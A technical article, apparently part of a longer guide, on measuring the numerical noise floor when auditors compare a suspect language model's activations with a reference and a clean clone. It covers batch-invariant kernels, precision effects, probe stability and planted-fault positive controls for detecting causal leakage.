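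Identical models can give different activations without any randomness in the computation. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Identical runs can differ randomly when they use atomic additions, in which processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues attribute differences in model outputs to this kind of thread timing. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation because the calculation that turns a prompt into activations normally contains no atomic additions. Yuan and colleagues compared different configurations and did not repeat the same one, so their data do not settle the matter.

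Atomic additions are common in one widely used kernel for the backward pass, which computes gradients. An auditor who uses gradients as well as activations may therefore see differences between runs that the forward pass alone wouldn't show.

PyTorch has a setting, use_deterministic_algorithms, that avoids operations whose results can vary between identical runs, but it doesn't make matrix multiplication independent of the batch size. An auditor could turn it on, run the reference with 8 prompts at a time and the clone with 32, and still find a difference. To make training repeatable as well, LMSYS used both this setting and batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's "deterministic inference" option switches to batch-invariant kernels, so "deterministic" in an audit's methods section could mean either the PyTorch setting or the use of those kernels.

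### How much the outputs change

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on finished answers. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, always selecting the most probable next token. They ran each model on each benchmark under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated every run in bfloat16, float16 and float32.

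The largest effects appeared in models that write out long chains of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points (nearly three problems) in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and 0 in float32. In bfloat16, the length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives shorter answers.

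Float16 was not always steadier than bfloat16. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME, the standard deviation was 6.00 points in float16 and 4.60 in bfloat16. Float32 was much steadier than both. On MATH500, more than 90 per cent of the Qwen-based reasoning model's answers diverged between configurations in bfloat16, compared with only 2.2 per cent in float32. Greater precision reduces the rounding differences but does not remove their cause.

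Small numerical changes can alter which token a model generates because the two most likely tokens are often almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in another. After the runs generated different words, each continued from its own text.

Before the answers diverged, the probabilities of the chosen tokens tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest reasons for both patterns but did not test them.

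Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of load by giving an SGLang server 1,319 school-level mathematics problems at three levels of traffic. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's response changed on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33. Many rounding differences never change a token, so activations can differ even when the output text is identical.

### Kernels that keep one order

Batch-invariant kernels add each token's values in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab uses a single kernel configuration for all shapes. For attention, it splits the earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. With 1,000 earlier tokens, there are always three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas otherwise there could be four of 250 for one batch and two of 500 for another. The server must also store cached and new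 tokens in the same layout before attention starts.

Thinking Machines Lab tested its batch-invariant kernels by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. With standard kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout.

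This consistency reduces speed, because the kernels can no longer adapt to each batch. Estimates of the slowdown vary even for a single operation, and they vary more for whole systems. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab puts the loss at about 20 per cent, while Gond and colleagues measured a 63 per cent lower peak speed for one of Llama 3.1 8B's matrices.

| Measurement by | Program and model | Cost of the batch-invariant mode |
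|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B | 34 per cent more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | 24 to 36 per cent lower throughput |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, three large models | Up to 74 per cent lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang and vLLM, two models on four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token in SGLang, 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM |

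The highest figures in the last row include runs in which requests arrived faster than the server could finish them, so waiting time inflated the ratio. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the standard. It keeps several fast kernels and fixes only the values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen.

These slowdowns matter a lot to a company with millions of users, but an auditor comparing two models on a few hundred prompts can usually wait.

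### Verifying tokens or fixing the shape

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, leaves the fast kernels in place and checks their output afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. Process the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other requests.
2. Generate a run of tokens, typically 32 to 64, in whatever batches the server happens to form.
3. Replay those tokens together in a pass of fixed shape, and compare the results.
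4. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch, take the next one from the replay, and generate the rest again. The replay's keys and values replace those in the cache.

The replay is repeatable because its shape is fixed, and most kernels add in the same order whenever the shape is the same. Mismatches are uncommon, and more than half of the requests finished without one. When a mismatch occurs, longer runs of tokens waste more work. In one test, the server recomputed 6.8 per cent of tokens with runs of 32 and 46.4 per cent with runs of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore replay short runs from several requests together.

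Only requests that need repeatable output have to go through the replay. When 2 per cent of requests needed repeatable output, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds. When every request needed it, Xin and colleagues found that their own version of LLM-42 took about four to five times as long as Detent.

LLM-42 guarantees reproducible tokens, but the activations from its fast first pass still depend on the batch, so an auditor would have to record activations during the replay.

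Keeping the batch shape fixed from the start is simpler. CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, processes each prompt alone and then pads every generation batch to 256 places with dummy entries. It also fixes the order of all-reduce and turns off attention splits during generation. In tests on three models, 32 prompts produced identical tokens and log-probabilities whether run alone or in a batch of 32. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that a similar method added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to vLLM's response time, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it.

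An auditor has no other users to serve, so they can get much of this benefit without special software by running the reference and the suspect on the same prompts, in the same batches and order, with caching switched off. Corresponding operations then have the same shapes.

### Adoption and testing

The two major open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM, now offer a batch-invariant mode. In September 2025, SGLang's mode supported only dense models, not mixture-of-experts models. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues could run it on a mixture-of-experts model across four GPUs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature but lists tested models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek-V3 and several other mixture-of-experts models. An earlier vLLM page limited the mode to NVIDIA's H- and B-series GPUs. The mode now also covers older NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and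 Intel hardware, and a separate vLLM page describes support for Huawei's Ascend processors. Zhao and colleagues say that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 use deterministic execution for debugging and repeatable training.

Turning on batch invariance does not guarantee that it works on a particular machine. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA L4 GPUs with batch invariance enabled but passed on other hardware. Under tensor parallelism, vLLM's batch-invariant mode also does not yet support all-reduce operations whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes.

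Auditors can adapt Xin and colleagues' test procedure. They ran one request in a reference batch and compared the bits of its first 16 log-probabilities with those from 26 further runs. Two runs repeated the batch exactly, fourteen changed the other requests, four moved the request to another row, and six changed how much of the request's prompt came from the cache. Standard SGLang failed 9 of the 26 comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B and 5 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Standard vLLM failed 19 of the 24 that applied to the Llama model but 2 of 23 for the Qwen model, so results for one model are a poor guide to another. An auditor should compare the activations themselves, because a small internal difference can disappear in rounding before it reaches the log-probabilities.

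Even a mode that passes every comparison keeps the order of addition the same only within one set-up, so the reference and the clone still need to run on the same software and hardware, with the same number of GPUs.

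## How large the numerical floor is

Changing only the batch size typically moves a bfloat16 model's activations for the same prompt by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of their length. In float16 they move by less than 0.2 per cent, and in float32 by almost nothing. These figures come from Khatri, who studied whether numerical noise disrupts probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect, for example, deception or misuse.

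### The floor at the end of the prompt

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on sentences from film reviews, text messages, and the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each model processed the same inputs in batches of 4, 8 and 16, and in float32, float16 and bfloat16. Khatri recorded the residual stream after the third layer and at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the model's depth, each time for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. PyTorch's deterministic setting was on throughout, but it does not make results independent of batch size.

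Each comparison was between two runs of the same model, so the second run was in effect a clean clone of the first. The table gives the median relative L2 distance at the last prompt token, over all depths and datasets. An asterisk means the two runs also used different GPUs.

| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | – |
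| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| Float32 to float16 | 0.0016* | 0.0011* | – |
| Float32 to bfloat16 | 0.010* | 0.0085* | 0.0044 |

Gemma has no float16 figures because its activations overflowed that format.

In float32, changing the batch size left 99.9 to 100 per cent of the Llama and Qwen vectors identical in every bit, while Gemma's vectors changed by about one part in two million. It is unclear whether the model or the GPU caused this difference. The two larger models did not fit on an NVIDIA L4 GPU in float32, so Khatri ran them on an A100 and used the L4 for everything else. Float32 may not give a floor of exactly zero on another machine, because the floor depends on which kernels run and on the shape of the batch.

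The change of GPU also affects the starred figures, which combine the effects of number format and hardware. It does not affect the batch-size rows, because both runs in each comparison used the same GPU.

The comparison between batch size and number format is cleaner for Gemma, because all its runs used the L4. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved its activations by 0.0049, slightly more than the 0.0044 from switching between float32 and bfloat16. A bfloat16 clone run at a different batch size can therefore be farther from the reference than a float32 copy of the same model. Khatri does not generalize from this, because the margin is 11 per cent and comes from one model.

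If the float32 run is nearly exact and each bfloat16 run differs from it by 0.0044, two bfloat16 runs with unrelated errors would be √2 × 0.0044, or about 0.0062, apart. The measured distance is smaller, which suggests that the two runs share some of their rounding errors.

### Why bfloat16 is about eight times as noisy as float16

Bfloat16 has three fewer mantissa bits than float16, so the step between neighbouring values is 2³ = 8 times as large. Khatri also found that, for Llama and Qwen, the two runs' values for a typical coordinate were three steps apart in both formats. This is consistent with the measured distances, which were 7.8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16 for Llama and 7.7 times as large for Qwen.

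The same reasoning underestimates the noise in float32. A float32 step is 1/65,536 the size of a bfloat16 step, which would put Gemma's float32 floor at about 0.00000007. The measured floor is more than six times as large, and a typical coordinate moved 33 steps instead of 4. This is probably because rounding the GPU's float32 totals to 16 bits hides most small differences between two runs, while a float32 result keeps them.

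These figures are medians, and individual distances vary widely. At the third layer in bfloat16, the distances between batch sizes ranged from 0.001 to about 0.03, apart from 24 vectors (0.04 per cent) that did not change. Testing a clone on only a handful of prompts could easily miss the upper end of that range.

### A check on other models

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found similar distances. Comparing a batch of 1 with a batch of 8 at the same precision gave a relative distance of 0.0127. Comparing bfloat16 with float16 gave 0.0105 for TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.0219 for Qwen2.5-3B, so the same format change can produce twice as much noise in one model as in another.

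Du and colleagues also tried to predict the distance between two number formats from the design of the model. Their estimate for a model with L layers is

distance ≈ L × α × |ε₁ − ε₂|,

where α is the size of a typical layer's update relative to the vector it is added to, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the unit roundoffs of the two formats. A layer's rounding error is proportional to its update, which is much smaller than the whole residual-stream vector. TinyLlama has 22 layers and an α of about 0.05, so the estimate is 22 × 0.05 × (0.0039 − 0.0005), or about 0.004. The measured distance was 2.6 times as large. The formula gives a rough idea of what to expect, but an auditor still has to measure the floor.

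Du and colleagues report cosines as well, which makes it possible to check how the two measures relate. If the noise is perpendicular to the original vector and has relative length r, then

cosine ≈ 1 − r²/2.

For r = 0.0105, this gives 0.999945, and Du and colleagues measured 0.99994. An auditor who reports cosines therefore needs at least five or six decimal places to see the floor.

### How the noise behaves

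Each batch size seems to produce its own sample of rounding noise, rather than larger batches pushing activations steadily in one direction. Khatri tested this on 224 sets of three runs in the 16-bit formats. Under steady drift, the distance from batch size 4 to batch size 16 would equal the distance from 4 to 8 plus the distance from 8 to 16. In every set, the three distances were closer to being equal than to fitting this pattern. Assuming equal distances gave a typical error of 1.5 per cent at the prompt, compared with 50 per cent for assuming steady drift. An auditor therefore cannot remove the noise by subtracting a correction for each batch size.

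The noise also grows little with depth. The relative distance typically grew by a factor of 1.01 from one layer to the next. Deeper layers were only about 1.6 times as noisy as the third layer, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 6.4, so a floor measured at one layer may be too low for another. Input length and the size of the activation vector explained almost none of the variation.

Absolute distances can exaggerate how much numerical noise grows with depth. Du and colleagues measured the distance between TinyLlama's residual-stream vectors in bfloat16 and float16. It rose from 0.0021 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last, an increase of about 445 times. But the vectors also became much longer, so the relative distance started at 0.39 per cent and stayed below 1.3 per cent. An auditor who plotted only absolute distances might conclude that something in the later layers had changed,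 when most of the increase came from the growth of the vectors.

Comparing whole sets of activations hides the noise almost completely. Khatri's CKA scores at the prompt never fell below 0.995. The local arrangement of the vectors was less stable. For each input, Khatri found the ten inputs with the closest activations in each run, then divided the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.99 in float16 and 0.95 in bfloat16, and the lowest score was 0.70. Replacing one of the ten neighbours lowers the score to 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.95 corresponds to about one replacement for every four inputs.

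These replacements happen because some neighbours are almost equally close, so a small disturbance can change their order. An audit method that groups activations into clusters or looks up nearest neighbours will therefore be more sensitive to noise than one that compares whole datasets. Khatri found that the noise tended to be largest in the directions in which the activations vary most, so an auditor cannot avoid it by looking only at those directions.

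### A twin run and a cosine floor

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) uses the numerical floor as a check on its study of how language models represent emotions. The study covers six models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell ran the models on short stories about 171 emotions and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards to get one vector per story.

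Hollowell's version of the clean-clone control is a twin run. It extracted 6,840 story vectors, 40 for each emotion, in two ways on the same accelerator (the processor that runs the model). One method stopped at the layer of interest, and the other continued to the end of the model. Every pair of vectors matched bit for bit, so the numerical floor for stopping early was exactly zero on that machine.

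Changing the number format slightly changed Hollowell's vectors. Those extracted in bfloat16 and float32 had an average cosine of at least 0.999994 at all three model sizes, which corresponds to a relative distance of at most about 0.0035 if the noise was perpendicular to the vectors. Khatri found somewhat larger distances, 0.0044 to 0.010, for the same change of format. Hollowell's distances may be smaller because Hollowell averaged over many tokens, which would let some of the rounding errors cancel out.

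Hollowell also measured how much of the error came from each coordinate, using the pair of vectors with the lowest cosine at each model size. The largest share from any one coordinate was 7 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter model and 3 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, one coordinate out of 4,608 accounted for 97.6 per cent. Large language models often have a few coordinates with extremely large values, and a rounding error there can outweigh the errors everywhere else. An auditor who sees an unexpectedly high floor should check whether one coordinate is responsible.

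The effect of changing the hardware is less clear. Hollowell compared stored vectors from two of the base models with new ones from a later accelerator, and reports that they moved by "a few parts in a thousand". Hollowell then says that the fourth decimal of a cosine is noise when the vectors come from different accelerators. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the vectors moved by a relative distance of 0.003, the cosine would fall by only about 0.0000045, far too little to affect the fourth decimal. If the cosine itself fell by 0.003, the third decimal would change.

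The appendix that describes the twin run gives no figure for the difference between accelerators. Hollowell's *Gemma Emotion Vectors* reports that the original vectors for the 27-billion-parameter base model came from an NVIDIA H100 GPU, but it does not name the later accelerator. These results therefore don't provide a reliable floor for comparisons across hardware. An auditor who cannot keep both models on the same type of GPU can measure the effect of the hardware by running the clone on each type.

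### Why generated tokens need separate treatment

At the end of the prompt, both runs have processed the same text. Once they start generating, rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and from then on the distance also includes the effect of processing different text.

Khatri's models generated 20 tokens for each input, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows how often changing the batch size led to a different token.

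| Format | First token differs | 20th token differs |
|---|---|---|
| Float32 | 0% | 0% |
| Float16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Bfloat16 | 2.1% | 25.1% |

The float32 row covers 5,610 comparisons for each of the three models, and none showed a difference at any recorded position. The activations at generated tokens were rarely bit-identical, even in float32, but they typically differed by less than one part in a million.

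Ordinary numerical noise can change which token a model picks when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Du and colleagues compared bfloat16 and float16 runs of TinyLlama on 100 mathematics problems and found that the text differed on 59. The last-layer activations were no farther apart on those 59 problems than on the others, but the gap between the scores of the top two tokens was about 150 times smaller. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16. The share of answers that change is therefore a poor guide to the size of the floor, because it depends heavily on how often the top two tokens are nearly tied.

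When the tokens differ, the distance is much larger. In bfloat16 at the 20th generated token, Khatri found that third-layer distances fell into two groups. About three quarters were still the size of rounding noise, typically around 0.003. Most of the rest were around 1, so the difference was about as long as the activation vector itself. Only 1.5 per cent fell between the two groups.

Averages of such data can be misleading. If 75 per cent of the distances are 0.003 and 25 per cent are 1, the mean is about 0.25, more than 80 times the actual noise. The median is 0.003, which does not show that a quarter of the comparisons involved different text. Measures of whole datasets change too. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, CKA between batch sizes fell to 0.64 by the 20th token. Two runs of identical weights can therefore produce a score that an auditor might take as strong evidence that somebody had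 altered a suspect model.

Auditors can find these cases in old recordings because the gap between the two groups is large. Khatri counted two runs as reading different tokens when their third-layer distance was above 0.1. The resulting estimates of the share of runs that had diverged were, on average, within about one percentage point of the true figures. However, the test only detects a difference in the token the model is currently reading, so it can miss runs that produced different words earlier and then happened to reach the same token. Saving the tokens and comparing them directly is safer.

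### Giving both models the same text

The solution is to generate the text once, save its token IDs, and feed the whole sequence to both models. Neither model then chooses its own next token, so the auditor can compare activations at every position, including those in the answer.

*DiFR* (2025) uses this approach to check whether a company that runs a language model for others is running it correctly. The company generates an answer, and a verifier then feeds the prompt and answer through the model as one input. This produces the activations for all positions in parallel, so it can be three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

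The text can also come from the suspect. To study what happens inside the suspect when it gives a suspicious answer, an auditor can save that answer and feed it to the reference. The clone should be given the same answer, so that the floor applies to the text under investigation.

Both models also need to process the text in the same way. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that float16 models generated different tokens depending on whether they used a cache, even with the same input and hardware. The difference was repeatable, so running each version several times would not have revealed it. If an auditor recorded the suspect's activations during generation and the reference's while it read the finished answer in one pass, the distance between them would include this effect. It is better to discard the activations from generation and have both models read the finished text.

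### What the noise does to probes

Khatri tested how much this noise matters for a practical use of activations by training 768 probes to recognize positive film reviews or spam messages. Khatri trained each probe on activations recorded at a batch size of 4 in one number format, then tested it on activations from the other batch sizes and formats.

At the end of the prompt, the noise had almost no effect on the probes. Across 1,392 tests, a probe's accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. When Khatri compared the probes' classifications of the same input in two runs, only 0.076 per cent changed. When the model ran in float32 and only the batch size changed, none of the 201,960 classifications changed, including those at generated tokens.

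The probes were less consistent on generated text, but mainly because the text itself had changed.

| Generated token | Verdicts changed, all inputs | Same tokens in both runs | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Khatri counted two runs as having the same tokens if they matched at the four recorded positions. Some of these runs may have had different tokens between those positions, which could explain part of the low rate of changes that remained.

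At the 20th token, 2.76 per cent of the verdicts differed, but accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out, with 6,671 verdicts switching one way and 6,813 the other. The same could happen in an audit that compares only the average scores of the clone and the reference, so the auditor should compare their scores on each input.

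Numerical noise changes a decision more easily when the options are close. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16, 0.14 per cent of the probes' classifications at the prompt changed, while the model's next token changed 2.1 per cent of the time, about 15 times as often. Both figures come from the same activations. The probes only had to separate two fairly distinct classes, whereas the next token comes from a very large vocabulary in which the top candidates are often nearly tied.

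Recognizing spam and positive reviews is also easier than many of the tasks auditors would want probes for. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to noise, because they often have to decide closer cases with very few false alarms. The study also used batches of at most 16 and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so its noise floors may not apply to larger models split across several GPUs.

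## When the clone reads exactly zero, and why zero needs a positive control

Some comparisons of identical models have no numerical floor. If two runs use the same weights, inputs, kernels, batch shapes and hardware, the distance between them is usually exactly zero, so any other value, however small, means that something differed. But a broken comparison can also give zero.

Hollowell's twin run and most of Khatri's float32 comparisons at the end of the prompt gave exact zeros. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports another. The researchers recorded a forward pass as a CUDA graph, a saved list of GPU operations that the computer can replay without rerunning the Python code. The replay's scores for every possible token exactly matched those from the ordinary pass.

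### Comparing one model with itself on two inputs

*The Mask Is Not the Model*, by Kim, Hong and colleagues, builds an audit around an exact zero. It compares a single model's activations on two inputs that differ only in the last token. A language model that predicts one token at a time must not use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so the difference in activations at every earlier position should be exactly zero. A model that breaks this rule can look better than it is, because during training and testing it has some information about the tokens it is supposed to predict.

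The audit has five steps:

1. Make a random sequence of tokens, and a copy with a different last token.
2. Attach a hook to every layer. A hook is a small function that runs whenever the layer does and can copy out the layer's result.
3. Run the model on both sequences with caching switched off.
4. For each layer ℓ, compute Δ(ℓ) = max |h₁(ℓ) − h₂(ℓ)|, where h₁ and h₂ are the layer's activations in the two runs and the maximum covers every coordinate at every position except the last.
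5. Report the first layer where Δ(ℓ) exceeds a threshold τ. If there is none, report that the model is clean.

This test closely resembles a clone test. At every position but the last, both runs have the same weights, tokens and sequence length, so the arithmetic should match as it would between a reference and its clone. But the two tests detect different faults. Kim and colleagues' test could not reveal a loading error because they loaded each model only once, while a clone test gives both models the same text and so would miss that both are using later tokens.

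Kim and colleagues compared both values and bits on four models (SmolLM2-135M, Qwen3-0.6B, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-130M), and all 106 layers matched exactly. The tests used float32 and 48-token sequences. Scanning SmolLM2 took at most half a second on an ordinary processor. Because a clean model gave exactly zero, every threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ led to the same verdicts.

A test that compares two different code paths has no such advantage. Kim and colleagues also ran SmolLM2 on a text one token at a time, using a cache, and compared the results with those from processing the whole text at once. The model had no fault, but the largest difference was 0.000185, which exceeded the test's threshold of 0.0001 and caused a false alarm. Planted faults produced differences of around 10, so a higher threshold would have worked, but an auditor would have to find a suitable one for each model and number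 format.

### Planting faults

To check that their test could find a leak, Kim and colleagues planted eight kinds of fault in eight models, each at an early, a middle and a late layer. One fault moved every activation vector one position earlier, so each position received the next position's vector. Another added the average over the whole sequence to every position, which mixed in information from later tokens. The test identified the exact layer in all 192 cases.

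On four of the models, Kim and colleagues compared their test with other methods.

| Method | Faults detected, out of 96 | Faults traced to the right layer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every layer on two inputs | 96 | 96 |
| Compare only the final scores on two inputs | 96 | 0 |
| Trace gradients back to later tokens | 96 | 96 |
| Shuffle the second half of the text and check predictions in the first | 71 | 0 |
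| Inspect the attention mask, which blocks attention to later tokens | 0 | 0 |

Recording every layer helped to locate these faults but not to detect them, since all of them were visible in the final scores. The mask inspection found nothing because the faults were in the layers' outputs and left the masks unchanged.

These faults were at full strength, so a perfect score does not show how weak a fault the test can detect. Kim and colleagues examined this on SmolLM2 by scaling the added average by a factor ε and reducing ε over 15 orders of magnitude. The table shows the smallest ε at which the test still identified the right layer.

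| Number format | Threshold 10⁻⁶ | Threshold 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Float32 | 10⁻⁶ at layers 1 and 15, 10⁻⁷ at layer 28 | 10⁻¹⁰ at all three layers |
| Float64 | 10⁻⁵ at all three layers | 10⁻¹³ at layers 1 and 15, 10⁻¹⁴ at layer 28 |

At the usual threshold of 10⁻⁶, float32 appears more sensitive than the more precise float64 because of rounding error. In float64, the difference at layer 15 was 0.679 times the fault size ε, so a fault of 10⁻⁶ should produce a difference of about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, just under the threshold. The same fault crossed the threshold in float32, so rounding error must have added to the true signal. The distortion was greater for weaker faults. At ε = 10⁻⁹, float32 gave a difference of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, some 22 times the true signal.

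Such a reading is still evidence of a fault, because the clean model gives exactly zero, but its size is a poor measure of the fault's strength. The exact zero also let Kim and colleagues lower the threshold to 10⁻¹⁴ without causing false alarms, which made the float32 test at least a thousand times more sensitive.

At ε = 10⁻¹¹ and below, the fault disappeared in rounding and the float32 difference at the altered layer was exactly zero, so no threshold could detect it. The limit for this fault and model is therefore around 10⁻¹⁰, much smaller than float32's unit roundoff of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This is probably because the test takes the largest difference among thousands of coordinates. Some of those coordinates are near zero, where float32 values are much closer together.

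Kim and colleagues initially missed some of the extra precision of float64 because their code mistakenly converted the activations to float32 before subtracting them, which rounded away small differences. An auditor should do any rounding after the subtraction.

Detection limits also vary between models, so a limit measured on one is not safe to use for another. With the threshold at 10⁻⁶ and the fault in a middle layer, the smallest ε at which the test identified the right layer was 10⁻⁵ for four models and 10⁻⁷ for Gemma-3-1B. For LFM2-1.2B, the test located every full-strength fault but identified the wrong layer for every fault with ε of 0.1 or less. In these weaker cases, a fault at layer 8 always appeared to start at layer 11, and Kim and colleagues could not explain why.

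### Three models that ignored their input

Three models from the Falcon-H1 family, with about 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, gave zero at every layer. Kim and colleagues then planted their 24 faults in each model, and the test detected none of them.

They confirmed that the code for planting faults was running, then compared the models' final scores on the two inputs. Even at the last position, where the tokens differed, the scores were identical. At the start of the model, the vectors for the two tokens differed by only 3.8 × 10⁻²³. As loaded, the models produced scores that did not depend on the input tokens. Nothing else looked wrong, since the scores had a plausible size, varied from position to position and contained no NaNs.

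Kim and colleagues did not find the cause. During loading, the software had warned that some optional fast kernels were missing and that it had skipped some compiled components, but these warnings may be unrelated. The results are therefore not evidence that the published Falcon models are faulty. After this episode, Kim and colleagues reported a model in their main survey as clean only if the test had found every fault planted in the same loaded copy.

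A clone test would also have missed the problem, because a clone of one of these models would match its reference on every prompt. The auditor might then conclude that the whole pipeline was working. Running two clearly different prompts through one model would expose the problem, because their activations should differ.

That check also helps explain a failed positive control. In later tests, a Falcon-H1 model did respond to its input, but planted faults still had no effect because the code could not alter results in the form the model's layers returned them. A score of 0 out of 24 can therefore mean either that the model does not respond to its input or that the planted fault never took effect. Kim and colleagues treat the later clean result as provisional.

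### Faults that short prompts cannot reach

Kim and colleagues' main survey used sequences of 48 tokens, which was too short for some models. Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of accessing each earlier token directly. In these layers, the software processes the text in chunks of 256 tokens for Zamba2 and 128 for Nemotron-H, and passes information from each chunk to the next. A 48-token sequence fits in a single chunk, so it doesn't test the code that connects chunks.

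That code added numbers along the wrong dimension of an array, so earlier chunks could receive information from later ones. In Nemotron-H, the difference was exactly zero for sequences of 64, 127 and 128 tokens, but 0.74 for 192 tokens. In Zamba2, changing a token at position 400 altered the model's scores from position 256 onwards. When Kim and colleagues replaced the faulty lines with the correct version from another model, the difference fell to exactly zero in both models.

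Planted faults do not protect against this mistake, because a fault in a layer's output is visible at 48 tokens whatever the chunk size. The positive control can succeed while the test misses a real defect elsewhere. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing on sequences longer than any chunk, window or similar length in the model's settings. They retested Gemma-3-1B, which has a 512-token attention window in some layers, on 1,536 tokens and still found no difference.

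The same rule applies to a comparison of two models. Suppose an auditor accidentally loads a clone with an attention window of 1,024 tokens instead of 512. On prompts of up to 512 tokens, both windows cover the whole text, so the activations can match exactly. The mistake shows only on longer prompts.

The error in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H was in PyTorch code that runs when certain optional fast kernels are missing. Kim and colleagues did not test the fast kernels, so their results do not show whether a server using them would have the same problem.

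The shuffling test in the earlier table similarly missed 25 of the 96 faults, including all 24 that let each position see one token ahead. For those 24, information from the shuffled half of the text could not travel far enough to affect the predictions that the test measured, so the change was exactly zero and lowering the threshold would not have helped.

### Checking whether a small difference is real

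Two other models gave differences of about 0.00001 instead of zero. To find out why, Kim and colleagues disturbed one input vector by increasing amounts and checked whether the activations at earlier positions responded. Repeating the calculation would not have explained the differences, because it gave the same result every time.

| Size of disturbance | Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | Jamba-tiny | Zamba2-1.2B |
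|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000013 | 0 | 0.000025 |
| 0.01 | 0.000015 | 0 | 0.00012 |
| 1 | 0.000011 | 0.000015 | 0.0075 |

Zamba2's response grew about 300-fold, as expected if information were leaking. Granite's response hardly changed. Jamba's was zero for small disturbances and about 0.000015 for disturbances of both 0.1 and 1. Kim and colleagues attributed the Granite and Jamba results to rounding. At the smallest disturbance, Zamba2 and Granite gave similar readings, so a single measurement there could not have distinguished the real fault from the noise.

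Rounding differences are possible even though the tokens at the compared positions are identical. In Granite, a mixture-of-experts model, for example, changing the last token can send it to a different expert. That changes how many tokens the expert processes together, which may change the order of addition for all of them. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Other false zeros

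The auditor may have loaded the same model twice, through a wrong file path or a mislabelled checkpoint. Comparing the tensors of the suspect and the reference in memory will catch this.

With a LoRA suspect, the auditor may load the right base model but never apply the trained adapter. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* describes a common error in which users try to load a trained adapter with get_peft_model(), which attaches a new one instead. An auditor who does this has mistakenly labelled an untrained-adapter clone as the suspect.

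The library that supplies this function can also list the active adapters, but that list would not expose this error. In Hugging Face's own example, a newly created adapter appears as both enabled and active. Checking that the loaded matrices match those in the adapter file is safer. Warnings during loading are also worth checking. In *Lora*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, Mohan describes a checkpoint that loaded with a message about missing adapter weights in every layer.

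Hooks can fail without an error message. *Ab Initio Accuracy Beyond the Cutoff* (2026), a paper about simulating atoms, explains that replaying a CUDA graph bypasses Python. PyTorch hooks are Python functions, so they do not run during the replay. If the auditor's program stores activations in arrays initialized to zero, those arrays stay at zero for both models.

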